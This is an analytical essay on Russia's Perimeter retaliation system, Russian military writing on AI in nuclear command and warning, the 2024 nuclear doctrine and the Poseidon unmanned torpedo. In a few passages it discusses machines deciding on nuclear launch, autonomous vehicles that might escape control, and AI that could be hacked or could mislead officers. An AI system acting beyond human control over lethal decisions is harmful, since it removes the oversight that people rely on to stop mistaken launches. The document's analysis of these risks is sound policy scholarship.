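The officials' statements are weaker evidence than their rank suggests, because they would probably have made them in any case. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an analyst thinks it equally likely that the system can launch without a crew and that it cannot. Suppose also that officials would boast about it in 90 percent of cases if it could, and in 80 percent if it could not. After hearing a boast, the analyst should put the chance that it can at

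(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53 percent.

The boast has moved the estimate by three points. Belyakov's memorandum is very different. He was writing in secret to colleagues who could have checked his complaint, and he had no foreign audience to frighten. Suppose he would have complained that the proposal was neglected in 20 percent of cases if nobody was operating the automatic mode, but in only 1 percent if somebody was. Starting again from even odds, the chance that it was in operation falls to

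(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 5 percent.

Unfortunately the memorandum is evidence only for 1985, and no comparable document has appeared for the modernised system.

Khalin's claim is good evidence that an automatic mode exists but poor evidence that anyone plans to use it. He published it in *Veteran Missileman*, a newspaper for former missile officers, so he was probably not trying to threaten Washington. But he was describing a project he had led, and developers often claim more for a system than its users would. He may also know what the equipment can do without knowing what orders govern its use.

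Podvig thinks the unit's poster leaves no doubt that the site was never deactivated, but this source calls for some caution too, because a unit may well leave idle years out of its own history. The poster does cite numbered government decisions, however, and Karakayev's confirmation is consistent with it.

### Why secrecy misleads in both directions

Secrecy about Perimeter has left room for exaggeration. Few people have an interest in correcting it, because frightening stories attract readers in the West and suit Moscow as a deterrent.

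Repetition then makes the story seem more credible. Ryabikhin writes that what people know of Perimeter comes from rumours, mostly in Western media, but his own unconfirmed remark about AI software in the system comes from a Russian website. In September 2026, Marina Yesina's *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* (2026), in the Russian government's newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, stated as fact in its headline that Russia had modernised Perimeter, though the article attributes the finding to British and Danish journalists. A reader who found the same claim in Danwatch and in Rossiyskaya Gazeta might think that Moscow had confirmed it, but both reports came from the same investigation.

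Life.ru went much further a few days later, under a headline about how the Dead Hand's neural network would send NATO back to the Stone Age. It quotes a former research institute employee as saying that by the late 1990s a computer could order retaliation within 45 seconds of completing its checks. The article adds that the present system is faster still and has a neural network, for which it gives no source. The outlet receives support from a Russian ministry, and it illustrated the article with a picture made by ChatGPT. By contrast, the retired general Viktor Yesin did not describe any sensors or autonomous trigger when he discussed Perimeter in a 2018 interview, as the blog Russian Defense Policy noted.

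Purchases for the construction peaked in 2020 and 2021, years before the United States used bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence studies in Norway, told the journalists that Russia was protecting the site against all kinds of attack now that those bombs had been used. That may explain recent work, but not the earlier peak. According to the Russian business site BFM.ru (2026), The Sunday Times acknowledged that it could not confirm what some parts of the complex are for. BFM.ru also quoted Alexander Arbatov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, who considers foreign reports about the system mostly conjecture.

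The same secrecy makes it easy to miss automation that does exist. American intelligence tracked the 1984 trial of Perimeter without realising what it was. Construction at least leaves traces, such as the sensitive blueprints that defence construction officials were still attaching to public tenders as late as mid-2024, even though Russia had set up a closed database for them, according to The Moscow Times (2025). But engineers could change the software in a command post to remove the crew's approval from a launch sequence, or just as easily restore it, without altering anything a satellite can photograph.

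Outsiders also overlook public information. In 2022 Khalin described the work at Object 1335 in a publicly available newspaper, but if Danwatch is right, analysts continued to think the site was dormant.

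## Since 2009: what the missile forces have written about AI

Russian officers and engineers write about AI far more openly than they write about Perimeter. Oleg Shakirov surveyed much of this literature in *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. He relied mainly on Russian military journals for support tasks, warning and command, and on international relations journals for arms control. The two groups of authors only occasionally overlap. Officers concentrate on equipment and procedures, while scholars approach the same problems through diplomacy and politics.

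Officers writing in the military journals propose AI for nearly every task short of the decision to launch. Few express distrust of it, though they are writing mostly for colleagues and could say so if they felt it.

### The encyclopedia definition

In 2009, before the neural-network boom of the 2010s, the missile forces' encyclopedia defined military AI as a field of research into models, systems and devices that imitate human perception and logical reasoning in war. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, notes that the definition mostly covers narrow AI, meaning software built for particular tasks.

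The entry divides AI research into knowledge-based systems, neural networks and heuristic search. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to find a good answer without checking every possibility. The entry lists three uses for the missile forces: decision support, "intelligent" weapons (chiefly missile guidance) and expert systems.

An expert system stores specialists' knowledge as rules that a program can apply to new cases. A fault-finding program might, for example, hold the rule that falling pressure and rising temperature together mean a leaking valve. An expert system can also show which rules it used, so an engineer can find and correct a bad one. A neural network has no such rules to inspect. The encyclopedia puts both under one heading, although an officer would have good reason to trust them differently.

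People have the least to do in missile guidance. Stefanovich writes that a hypersonic glide vehicle such as Avangard needs intelligent guidance on board because steering it from outside is extremely difficult. An officer could accept this kind of guidance and still object to a machine deciding whether to launch Avangard.

### Supplies, spare parts and guards

In 2015 A. V. Isayev and three colleagues proposed an automated system for supplying units that operate mobile intercontinental missiles. According to Shakirov, they claimed it would shorten the whole management cycle by a factor of 1.9, information processing by a factor of 2.8, and decision-making by a factor of only 1.3. They also claimed that orders would be twice as likely to get through during nuclear or electronic warfare.

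The gains came from a mathematical model, so they are poor evidence of how the system would perform in the field. They do show where the delays would move. Suppose the cycle consists only of processing information and making decisions, and let *p* be the share of the old cycle spent on processing. Then

*p*/2.8 + (1 − *p*)/1.3 = 1/1.9, which gives *p* ≈ 0.59.

In an old cycle of ten hours, processing would have taken 5.9 hours and deciding 4.1. In the new one, processing would take 2.1 hours and deciding 3.2. Deciding would rise from 41 percent of the cycle to about 60 percent, so a commander who wanted to save more time would have to look for it there. Supply orders can wait while a person thinks, but faster processing would also make the officers' deliberation look like the main delay in early warning.

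The probability of supply orders getting through can double only if it starts at 50 percent or less, so Isayev and colleagues apparently expected the existing system to lose at least half of them under those conditions.

In 2018, Gaivoronsky, Kartunin and Voytsekhovsky presented a neural network that forecasts how much longer a component will keep working. They meant it for missile systems but tested it on air conditioners. Stefanovich thinks such forecasts could cut costs and keep missiles ready, because the service still has a lot of old equipment whose working life it has repeatedly extended.

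Air conditioners are a reasonable first test because they are common and fail often enough to provide examples. Missile parts that have outlived their planned service life are a harder case, because there may be almost no record of how parts of that age fail. The researchers wanted to use AI to keep proven equipment in service for longer, which is some evidence against the idea that a preference for such equipment keeps AI out of the missile forces.

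The missile forces have taken automation furthest in guarding their bases. Sergei Karakayev, their commander, has described automated systems such as Typhoon-M, which search for saboteurs with radar and optical sensors. The missile division at Kozelsk has remote-controlled guns. The Dym-2 system defends launch sites for Yars and Avangard missiles, and Shakirov reports that it can operate under human control or autonomously. The guard turrets planned for the new Sarmat missile would use neural networks to recognise people and objects, although researchers are still working on how the turrets would tell friend from foe.

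It is unclear whether Dym-2's autonomous operation includes opening fire. If it does, the missile forces have accepted the risk that a machine might shoot one of their own soldiers, while insisting that a person decide on a missile launch. That would suggest they are considering how much harm an error could do, since if they distrusted machines in general, they would have ruled out the autonomous gun as well.

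In 2021 Matvienko and Uvarov listed eight kinds of task that AI could perform in the missile forces. Most are support tasks, as the second column shows.

| Proposed task | Function |
|---|---|
| Managing communication networks and finding the best routes for traffic | Transmission |
| Protecting automated systems against intrusion | Support |
| Designing security systems and telecommunication networks | Support |
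| Supporting decisions in daily duty and in combat | Advice |
| Guarding bases and the patrol routes of mobile launchers with drones and robots | Support |
| Biometric identification and analysis of behaviour | Support |
| Processing sensor signals to judge the reliability of weapons | Support |
| Data input and pattern recognition | Several, possibly including warning |

These tasks do not include the launch decision, but some could affect it. For example, a network program that chose a bad route during an attack could delay an order. Shakirov recommends that nuclear-armed states study how AI in auxiliary systems might affect critical ones.

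Biometric identification and behaviour analysis would presumably be used to monitor the force's own personnel. The software might keep an impostor away from a terminal, but it might also lock out an officer who behaves unusually in a crisis, as most people would. This modestly supports the view that Russian leaders distrust their soldiers more than their machines. However, banks and airports use similar software, and any nuclear force has reason to check who is at the controls.

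### Warning: machines calculate and officers confirm

Lieutenant Colonel Andrey Zhuravlev argues that modern radars now produce more images than people can process. He wants neural networks to process them instead, to give commanders a fast and reliable picture of the airspace. General Anureev made much the same case for computers in the early 1970s. Anureev's computers followed equations that engineers could check, but Zhuravlev is asking officers to rely on software that learned from examples.

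Yury Anoshko, director general of Radio Technical and Information Systems, accepts AI for doing the mathematics and diagnosing faults in the warning stations. But he insists that people make any decision based on warning data, because a software error could have "irreversible consequences", and he cites the film *Terminator* as a warning. Though he comes from industry, he sides with the officers who turned down an automatic trigger in the 1980s, not with the senior figures in missile research and the defence industry who approved it.

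Sergey Suchkov, the head of the Main Centre for Missile Attack Warning, has given an example of this division of labour. When North Korea launched a missile in March 2022, Russian equipment detected it automatically. The duty personnel then analysed its flight parameters and made the final decision that the launch was real. Moscow's missile defences work in a similar way. According to Shakirov, the Don-2N radar can track more than 100 complex ballistic targets automatically, but operators must press the button to launch the interceptors.

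Suchkov's example shows that officers take part, but it is weak evidence that they would catch a mistake. The launch was real, so an officer who checked carefully and one who accepted whatever the screen showed would have given the same answer. A single North Korean missile also put Russia under far less pressure than a reported American attack would. Petrov's 1983 false alarm was a much better test because his equipment was wrong.

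Stefanovich describes more ambitious uses. Software could estimate the size of an attack, its source, the damage it would cause and the attacker's "possible intentions", and then help commanders develop a response. Most of these estimates start from measurements, since a radar track shows where a warhead came from and roughly where it will land. But a program would have to infer intentions from politics and past behaviour, and there has never been a nuclear attack on Russia for it to learn from. The KGB's computer model of the early 1980s had the same difficulty.

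Better analysis would also be of limited use without working sensors. In December 2025 Podvig judged in *Russian Nuclear Forces* that only one Russian early-warning satellite appeared to be operational, though he wrote soon afterwards that the satellites "may not be dead yet". If most of them have stopped working, software that merges satellite and radar data cannot provide a second, independent view of an attack.

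### Command: "automated, but not automatic"

Igor Fazletdinov has argued that no level of AI should exclude people from the control of nuclear weapons, and Shakirov finds a strong consensus on this among Russian military scholars. Russian Life's *War, Made Nuclear* (2023) identifies Fazletdinov as a lieutenant general and first deputy commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, and reports on his article in *Military Thought* about a new strategy that would foresee the use of nuclear weapons. He evidently wants commanders to be able to use these weapons and to make the decision themselves, so his caution about AI does not come from reluctance to use them.

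Karakayev says that the system for delivering combat orders is automated, because it needs human input, but not automatic, because it does not carry out a launch by itself. He also rejects the idea that advances in AI will let the missile forces do without duty shifts.

Karakayev's distinction does not specify which people have to act. Bruce Blair reported that Moscow could launch some missiles by radio without their crews. Such a system still counts as automated in Karakayev's sense if somebody in the General Staff has to send the order, even though the crew cannot refuse it. Keeping the duty shifts also would not settle how much the officers on them decide. Karakayev commands thousands of these officers and could hardly tell them that software would soon replace them.

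Karakayev's statement also seems to conflict with that of Viktor Khalin, the retired general who wrote in 2026 that Perimeter could carry out an automatic retaliatory strike. Both men could be right if Karakayev was describing the ordinary way of sending orders and Khalin a reserve mode that stays off in peacetime. If the leadership switched on that mode, someone could even count that as the required human input, although the system would then launch without any further decision. Su and colleagues find that states and experts still don't agree on what terms such as "human control" and "human-in-the-loop" mean, so a Russian official could use them sincerely and mean much less than a foreign listener assumes.

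Stefanovich is more direct about how the policy might change. He writes that a person always takes part in the decision to launch through Perimeter, but that fully automating a retaliatory strike is technologically feasible. He warns that if strategic stability deteriorated rapidly, "the pre-delegation of authority to 'machines' may well return to the agenda." It would be a return because Soviet officials considered an automatic mode more than once in the 1980s.

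According to Stefanovich, the Russian foreign ministry bases strategic stability on the ability to strike an enemy and assure retaliation. So his condition for automation, doubt about being able to retaliate, is close to the one in Horowitz's theory. He is a civilian scholar making a forecast, and he offers no evidence that anyone in the missile forces is preparing such a change. But his forecast suggests that the officers' consensus depends partly on their confidence that enough people and missiles would survive a first strike.

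He sees a much greater danger that officers might come to base their whole assessment of a situation on a machine's conclusions. This would not break Fazletdinov's rule or Karakayev's, because officers would still assess the attack, make the decision and use the weapons. But an enemy who corrupted the software's input data could then mislead the officers.

Most of the military authors still want this kind of software. Shakirov quotes some who complain that commanders must decide faster while receiving large amounts of varied and contradictory data. Andrey Kokoshin, a former deputy defence minister, hopes that AI will reduce the "fog of war" and give leaders a clear view of political and military events even during a cyberwar. Authors from the missile forces and from an army academy expect the contest between the two sides' command systems to decide future wars, which would make them reluctant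 to let only the enemy have such software.

### Burenok and the fashion for AI

Vasily Burenok expects AI to determine how effective armies are in combat, though he complained that people now call anything with a simple algorithm artificial intelligence. He headed the 46th Central Research Institute, which the defence ministry made its leading organisation for military AI in 2021.

Some of the work on the missile forces supports his complaint. Stefanovich presents the 2015 supply system as an example of AI in logistics, but Isayev and colleagues called it only an "automated" control system in their title. The 2018 forecasting program was a neural network. Karakayev himself describes the digital control systems that arrived with the Yars missile as automated, and sending a coded order over three redundant links requires no AI. Counting all of these as AI would greatly overstate how much learning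 software the missile forces have.

Burenok also has doubts about real AI. In a talk at a 2021 military forum, which became Burenok (2021), *Problems of using artificial intelligence systems in military affairs*, he set out eight problems. He was concerned with the law of war and did not discuss nuclear weapons, but several of his points apply to them:

- If an AI system decides to commit a war crime, it is unclear who should answer for it. Some specialists would blame the commander, but Burenok doubts that a commander could control such a system.
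- Hackers could insert malicious code. Some specialists expect a sufficiently advanced AI to defend itself, and Burenok replies that there is no convincing proof because no such AI exists.
- Jamming, electromagnetic radiation or the shock of explosions might drive a humanlike AI into something resembling madness.
- Soldiers might stop improving their knowledge and skills if AI solved most problems for them.

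A command post in a nuclear war would face the jamming, radiation and shock that Burenok lists. His point about skills also applies to early warning. Petrov doubted his computer partly because he knew the system well, and an officer who had relied on the software for years would be less able to overrule it. Anoshko's demand for a human decision would then achieve little.

Burenok dismisses the Pentagon's principles for the ethical use of AI as a declaration of good intentions with no way to enforce them. The same objection applies to Fazletdinov's principle. That principle would be more credible if Russia explained what physically prevents the software from acting alone, as the two-terminal rule does for the briefcases.

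Alexander Nemchenko went further in an October 2023 paper for a research centre connected with the air defence manufacturer Almaz-Antey. He called artificial intelligence the media counterpart of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence programme, which he regarded as a geopolitical bluff. His scepticism comes from inside the Russian defence world, but it reflects suspicion of American publicity more than fear of complicated machines, and AI has advanced a great deal since he wrote.

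### Do Russian officers distrust AI?

The officers mostly welcome AI in maintenance and radar processing, where errors can usually be corrected. They object mainly to its use in the launch decision and in decisions based on warning data, which suggests that they do not distrust AI as such. Burenok is a partial exception because he raises hacking and jamming, which could affect AI in any function, but he treats these as problems for engineers and lawyers to solve.

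This pattern is not distinctively Russian. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), by the American research organisation CNA, finds that the United States, Russia and China have all recognised AI's promise while modernising their nuclear forces. Riddle does call the Russian military's approach to AI conservative, but attributes this partly to existing problems in the armed forces.

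Western descriptions of Russian aims vary more than the Russian writing does. *Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) reports that the defence ministry sees AI as a decision-making tool and takes keeping a human in the loop as a guiding approach. Yet Fox News cites the same analyst for the view that integrating AI with nuclear command is at the top of Russia's list, and adds that the military ultimately wants AI involved in deciding when and how to use nuclear weapons. The two reports conflict only if "involved" means replacing a person rather than advising one, and the Russian military authors support only the advisory reading.

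The journals are a much better guide to what officers think than to what equipment they have, because lecturers at a military academy can publish a proposal without a budget, a contract or a commander who wants the result. The 2015 supply system was a model on paper, and the 2018 network had worked on air conditioners. The missile forces have robotic guns, but the neural networks for recognising people are planned for a future version.

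Russia may have more advanced systems than these articles describe, since an engineer who had installed a neural network in a warning centre could hardly write about it in an open journal. In 2022 the defence minister, Sergey Shoigu, approved a concept for developing and using weapons with AI, but the ministry has not published it. Officers publishing openly today also know that foreigners read their work. Pospelov and colleagues, who wrote about nuclear command in a secret journal in 1967, could be franker about delays and losses.

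Interest among the missile forces has continued since Shakirov's survey. Their academy scheduled a conference for October 2024 on controlling complex systems with "intelligent technologies", and its announcement listed autonomous control systems among the topics. Elsewhere in the armed forces, RT reported in October 2026 that signals troops in the Moscow Military District were using AI to plan and manage self-organising communication networks. These networks do not carry nuclear orders, but planning and managing such networks is one of the tasks on Matvienko and Uvarov's list.

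Karakayev traditionally gives an interview on 17 December, the anniversary of the missile forces' founding in 1959. The news Podvig drew from the 2025 interview was that the division at Kozelsk, which already had robotic guns to guard its silos, had finished replacing its old missiles with the Yars.

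## Since 2015: fear of a disarming strike and unmanned nuclear weapons

Stefanovich thought Russia might reconsider giving launch authority to machines if strategic stability deteriorated rapidly. It has since deteriorated a good deal. The last treaties limiting American and Russian missiles have ended, and Ukrainian drones have hit Russian warning radars and long-range bombers. If fear of a disarming strike pushes states toward automation, as Horowitz argues, the effect should be visible in Russia by now.

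Moscow has developed an unmanned nuclear weapon in these years, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle called Poseidon that would cross an ocean. But Moscow ordered the construction of a submarine to carry it before most of these pressures appeared.

### Threats to Russian retaliation

The oldest Russian complaint is about American missile defence. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, gives the usual Russian account, in which unlimited American defences led Moscow to develop new ways of delivering nuclear weapons, and Washington then used those weapons to justify work on its own arsenal. In 2025 Donald Trump announced Golden Dome, a much larger defence with interceptors in space. Even a small defence worries Moscow, because after an American first strike the defence would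 have to stop only the few missiles Russia had left.

Precise conventional missiles also threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. Stefanovich writes that non-nuclear weapons are approaching nuclear ones in their ability to perform strategic tasks, though not in destructive power. Perimeter is poorly suited to deterring such an attack because, by most accounts, it does nothing without evidence of a nuclear explosion. Moscow could drop that condition, but then a conventional bombing raid combined with a communications failure might start a nuclear war.

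The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had removed another danger by banning American and Soviet ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. The United States withdrew in August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile. Viktor Yesin (also spelled Esin), who led the main staff of the Strategic Missile Forces from 1994 to 1996, rejects the charge. His paper *A Russian View of the U.S. INF Withdrawal* (Esin 2019) puts the missile's maximum range at 480 kilometres. *The Post-INF European Missile Balance* (2020) holds that Russia had spent more than a decade developing missiles that either broke the treaty or stayed just below its limits. If so, Russia helped create the situation it feared.

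New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The United States is now free to load more warheads onto its existing missiles, which would help it attack Russian silos. Russia is free to do the same, so the treaty's end does not clearly favour either side. The loss of information may matter more, because planners tend to assume the worst when they know less about an opponent's forces. Russia had already suspended its part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023.

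In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Voronezh warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. In June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers at several airfields, including one in Siberia. These operations showed that cheap weapons could reach parts of Russia's nuclear forces undetected by a warning system built to detect ballistic missiles. Neither came close to disarming Russia, whose retaliation depends mostly on missiles.

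The attack on the radar also tested judgement, because an enemy might well begin a nuclear war by disabling Russia's radars. It would therefore be reasonable to program a system to treat a damaged radar as a sign of nuclear attack. But Russian officers and leaders knew that Ukraine had sent the drones and has no nuclear weapons.

### Yesin's argument about Perimeter

In November 2018, a month after Trump announced that he would leave the INF Treaty, the Russian weekly *Zvezda* interviewed Yesin. The interviewer asked whether Russia would have time to respond if American missiles near its borders could reach it in two or three minutes, or whether Perimeter would be its only hope. The National Interest's *Russia's "Dead Hand" Nuclear Doomsday Weapon is Back* (2018) translates his answer. Yesin said Perimeter was working and had even been improved, "but when it works, we will have little left",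 because Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike.

Yesin said that American missiles in Europe would leave Russia no choice but to replace its doctrine of retaliation with one of pre-emptive strike, according to Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* (2018), which translates an Interfax report on the interview. He also admitted that Russia still had no effective response to such missiles. In his 2019 paper, he gave their flight time as one to four minutes and proposed that Moscow announce a moratorium on deploying similar missiles in European Russia.

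Perimeter can deliver an order, but it can't protect the missiles that would receive it. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows the difference between these two problems. Suppose that Russia has 1,400 warheads ready to launch and that American defences can stop 50.

| Warheads that survive | Share that receive the order | Launched | Left after defences stop up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
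| 140 | 30% (ordinary links only) | 42 | 0 |
| 140 | 90% (with Perimeter) | 126 | 76 |
| 700 | 30% (ordinary links only) | 210 | 160 |
| 700 | 90% (with Perimeter) | 630 | 580 |

Perimeter triples the number of warheads launched in either case. Yet Russia launches more with 700 surviving warheads and poor communications than with 140 and Perimeter, which supports Yesin. But 76 nuclear warheads would still destroy dozens of cities. Whether that is "little" depends on how much destruction Moscow thinks it must threaten to deter an attack.

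His flight times also apply only to some targets. Eastern Latvia is nearly 600 kilometres from Moscow. A missile would have to average 2.5 kilometres per second to cover that distance in four minutes, which is possible. To cover it in one minute, it would have to average 10 kilometres per second, which is faster than a satellite in low orbit. The one-minute figure can therefore apply only to targets close to the border, such as St Petersburg. Several Russian missile divisions are in Siberia, roughly 3,000 kilometres from Latvia, and no missile launched from Latvia could reach them in four minutes.

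This distance weakens Yesin's case against Perimeter. If missiles from Europe destroyed Moscow in the fourth minute, a reserve system that reacted quickly could still launch the Siberian missiles before warheads from farther away reached them. The attacker could try to make everything land at once by launching the long-range missiles first, but that would give Russia more warning. Shorter flight times could therefore make pre-emption more tempting, as Yesin says, but they could also strengthen the case for removing the crew from Perimeter to save a few minutes, a conclusion he did not draw.

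Moscow has also lived with short flight times for decades. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov, 2026) puts the flight time from American submarines near Norway to Moscow at about ten minutes. The Russian military commentator Viktor Murakhovsky objected in 2018 that Washington was a long way from putting new missiles in Europe and that Yesin's change of doctrine was premature. *Russian Strategists Debate Preemption as Defense Against NATO Surprise Attack* (Velez-Green, 2018) described Russian strategists already arguing for pre-emption in March 2018, seven months before Trump's announcement, because they doubted that defence alone could stop a surprise attack.

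Yesin's testimony does not fit well with Horowitz's theory. He had held one of the highest posts in the missile forces and feared a disarming strike, but he did not ask for more automation. Interfax's *U.S. trying to renounce nuclear parity with Russia* reports that in 2018 he wanted Russia to respond to American policy with political and diplomatic measures first. He pointed to the weapons Putin had presented that March, including Poseidon, for the military part of the response.

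### The choices and the 2024 doctrine

A government that fears a disarming strike could make its forces harder to destroy, launch them on warning, use nuclear weapons earlier in a war, give subordinates authority in advance or automate retaliation. The best public evidence of what Moscow prefers is the nuclear doctrine that Putin approved on 19 November 2024, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). It does not mention Perimeter, automation or artificial intelligence. Because the doctrine is partly meant to influence foreign governments, it is better evidence of what Moscow wants them to believe than of Russia's war plans.

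| Possible answer | What machines would do | What the 2024 doctrine indicates |
|---|---|---|
| More mobile or better hidden forces | Navigate and communicate | Forces must be able to inflict unacceptable damage "under any circumstances"; no method given |
| Launch on warning | Detect and confirm an attack within minutes | Allowed after "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch |
| Earlier use | Help to plan strikes and choose targets | Lower threshold in a conventional war; no announced policy of pre-emption |
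| Human pre-delegation | Check the links and release codes | Centralised command; no provision for a dead president |
| Automatic retaliation | Decide that the conditions for launch hold | The president decides; nothing on machines |

Mobility is the safest of these, because leaders who expect their weapons to survive can wait. Russia already has missiles on trucks and submarines. But it is harder to send orders to moving weapons, so mobility still creates a need for better automated communications.

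Launch on warning makes sensor accuracy much more important. In *20 Minutes Before War*, the columnist Shurigin (2018) argued that missiles near the border would leave no time to assess a warning, so Moscow would treat any launch signal as real. Nobody would then have time to doubt an alarm as Petrov did in 1983. The doctrine's requirement for reliable data is reassuring only if Russia's sensors can supply it, and the country's satellite network may be down to one working spacecraft. Meeting this condition, or any other in the doctrine, permits nuclear use but does not oblige the president to launch.

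Moscow has gone furthest in allowing earlier use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* explains that the 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the existence of the state. The new version requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Russian experts disagree about how much this changes. In a discussion published by the Russian International Affairs Council, Vadim Kozyulin of the Diplomatic Academy called the threshold noticeably lower, while Prokhor Tebin of the Higher School of Economics thought the authorities had lowered it with restraint. Oleg Krivolapov, a specialist on the United States, reads the document as a promise to use nuclear weapons only in response to the listed forms of aggression, which would mean that Moscow has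 not adopted Yesin's pre-emptive doctrine.

A new condition in the document covers a "massive" launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and other craft that cross the Russian border. Kozyulin remarked that recent events could already have served as a pretext under this condition. Krivolapov noted that the leadership would decide what counts as massive. Although people can leave that word vague, software needs a threshold, and a badly chosen one would have made a Ukrainian drone raid grounds for a nuclear launch. The condition may increase demand for AI in warning systems, which have to sort hundreds of small, slow objects, but also make it harder to hand the launch decision to a machine.

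Another condition covers attacks on infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. The 2020 doctrine contained a similar clause, which the strike on the Armavir radar arguably met, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Moscow evidently treats these conditions as permitting rather than requiring a nuclear response, and people interpret them in context.

There is less evidence on pre-delegation. The doctrine calls for centralised command over nuclear weapons, including those outside Russia, and Stefanovich pointed out in the Council's discussion that Moscow emphasises keeping control of its weapons in Belarus. This is consistent with a leadership that does not want subordinates or allies to decide whether to use them. But the rule that the president decides would not necessarily exclude Perimeter, since a president who activated it in a crisis could be said to have decided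 in advance.

### Poseidon

Poseidon first attracted wide attention in November 2015, when details of it leaked under the name Status-6. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), relaying the Russian newspaper Izvestia, describes it as a robotic vehicle about 20 metres long and 2 metres across, with a reactor that may drive it at 110 to 130 kilometres per hour. The Rubin design bureau in St Petersburg led its development. Vesti (2026), repeating a report in Military Watch Magazine, gives a range of about 10,000 kilometres and says the submarine Khabarovsk can carry up to six.

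Of Russia's recent weapons, Poseidon is the hardest to reconcile with the stereotype that its armed forces prefer simple, proven equipment. It combines a reactor, a nuclear warhead and a navigation system in an unmanned hull. Russia could have met the same need by adding warheads or decoys to ordinary missiles.

A reconciliation is possible. According to Ifeng, the idea of a giant thermonuclear torpedo goes back to the 1950s, so the designers were again returning to an old concept with newer components. Poseidon may also be simple to use, even though it is complicated to build, because a submarine crew would release it much like an ordinary torpedo and would not have to get close to a defended coast. But Poseidon does rule out a general unwillingness to trust unmanned machinery with a nuclear warhead.

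Moscow's reasons for developing unmanned nuclear weapons are hard to establish. Lrytas' *Rusija atlieka naujo povandeninio laivo, skirto leisti branduolinius dronus, bandymus* (2026) dates the contract for the Khabarovsk, a submarine designed to launch nuclear drones, to June 2012 and the start of its construction to July 2014. The end of the INF Treaty and the strikes on radars and bombers came too late to explain that decision. American missile defence came early enough and could explain it, since a weapon that travels under water avoids it completely. Another possible motive, which Horowitz raises in Boulanin's volume, is that a country that expects an enemy to hack its communications may prefer a vehicle that follows preloaded instructions. He also recalls that in 2012 the commander of Russia's long-range aviation, Anatoly Zhikharev, said that Russia could have an unmanned nuclear bomber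 by the 2040s.

#### Finding the target

Russia has not published how Poseidon navigates. Satellite navigation signals barely penetrate seawater, so a submerged vehicle relies mainly on inertial navigation, in which instruments measure every turn and change of speed and a computer uses these measurements to estimate the position. Small errors accumulate with distance. If the error were 0.1 percent of the distance travelled, Poseidon would be 8 kilometres off course after 8,000 kilometres.

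It could correct this by using sonar to compare the seabed with a stored map, but that requires a good map of the route, and an enemy might hear the sonar. Surfacing for a satellite fix would also risk detection. An error of several kilometres might not matter much for a megaton-class warhead aimed at a coastal city, but it could run the vehicle aground in a narrow channel.

How much the software has to decide depends on the target. A city does not move, so Poseidon could follow a planned route with some rules for avoiding obstacles, without learning software. Sputnik (2026) reports that Vladimir Maltsev, who heads a Russian movement that supports the navy, told a maritime forum that Poseidon could strike groups of ships as well as coasts. But a ship moving at 50 kilometres per hour can cover 4,000 kilometres during an 80-hour Poseidon journey. Poseidon would have to receive new coordinates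 or search for the ships itself. If it searched, it would have to tell them apart from other ships and so choose a target for a nuclear weapon.

Stefanovich lists further uses, including gathering information and laying mines precisely. He considers AI very useful in all of them but also very dangerous, because the vehicles might escape control or run into an opponent's drones. In such an encounter, each side's software would have to interpret the other's behaviour with no officer present.

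#### Calling it back

At an assumed 100 kilometres per hour, the journey takes

8,000 km ÷ 100 km/h = 80 hours,

or three days and eight hours. At the higher speeds that Ifeng gives, it would take between about 62 and 73 hours. An intercontinental missile covers a similar distance in about half an hour, and nobody can recall it. Poseidon would give leaders days in which to discover a false alarm or agree a ceasefire, provided they could still reach it.

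Communicating with the vehicle is difficult because seawater absorbs radio waves. Very low frequency signals penetrate only tens of metres. Extremely low frequency signals go deeper but carry information so slowly that sending a few characters takes minutes. In Boulanin's volume, Topychkanov writes that people could in theory supervise the whole mission through a wire antenna trailing behind the vehicle. He doubts they could do this in combat without losing the connection or giving away the vehicle's position. A long wire would also cause drag at 100 kilometres per hour.

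Sound travels much farther through water, at about 1.5 kilometres per second. It would take roughly an hour and a half to cross 8,000 kilometres, which is acceptable on an 80-hour journey. But the vehicle would have to pick out the signal over its own noise, and an enemy could hear it too. A recall order can be very short, which helps with every slow channel, but it must contain a code that an enemy can't guess or imitate, or the enemy could send the recall.

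Poseidon's designers have to choose what it does when it receives no signal. If it continues unless recalled, a broken link turns a mistaken launch into an attack. If a recall had, say, a 70 percent chance of getting through, three in ten mistaken launches would still end in a nuclear explosion, perhaps days after everyone knew of the mistake. If Poseidon instead stops unless it receives regular confirmation, an enemy can defeat it by destroying the transmitters.

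The designers of Perimeter faced the always/never dilemma in this same form. Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military analyst, told Izvestia that Poseidon guarantees a nuclear response against any opponent's coast. A weapon for that purpose would have to work after Russian transmitters were destroyed. Its designers therefore had a strong reason to let it continue its mission without receiving signals, but nobody outside the programme knows whether they did.

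Boltenkov also suggested that Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean until it received a signal to start. Waiting 1,000 kilometres from its target would shorten the journey to ten hours. But a nuclear weapon would then lie unattended for weeks or months, and the launch order would have to reach it over the same poor channels. Horowitz warns that an enemy might hack, deceive or capture an unmanned nuclear vehicle.

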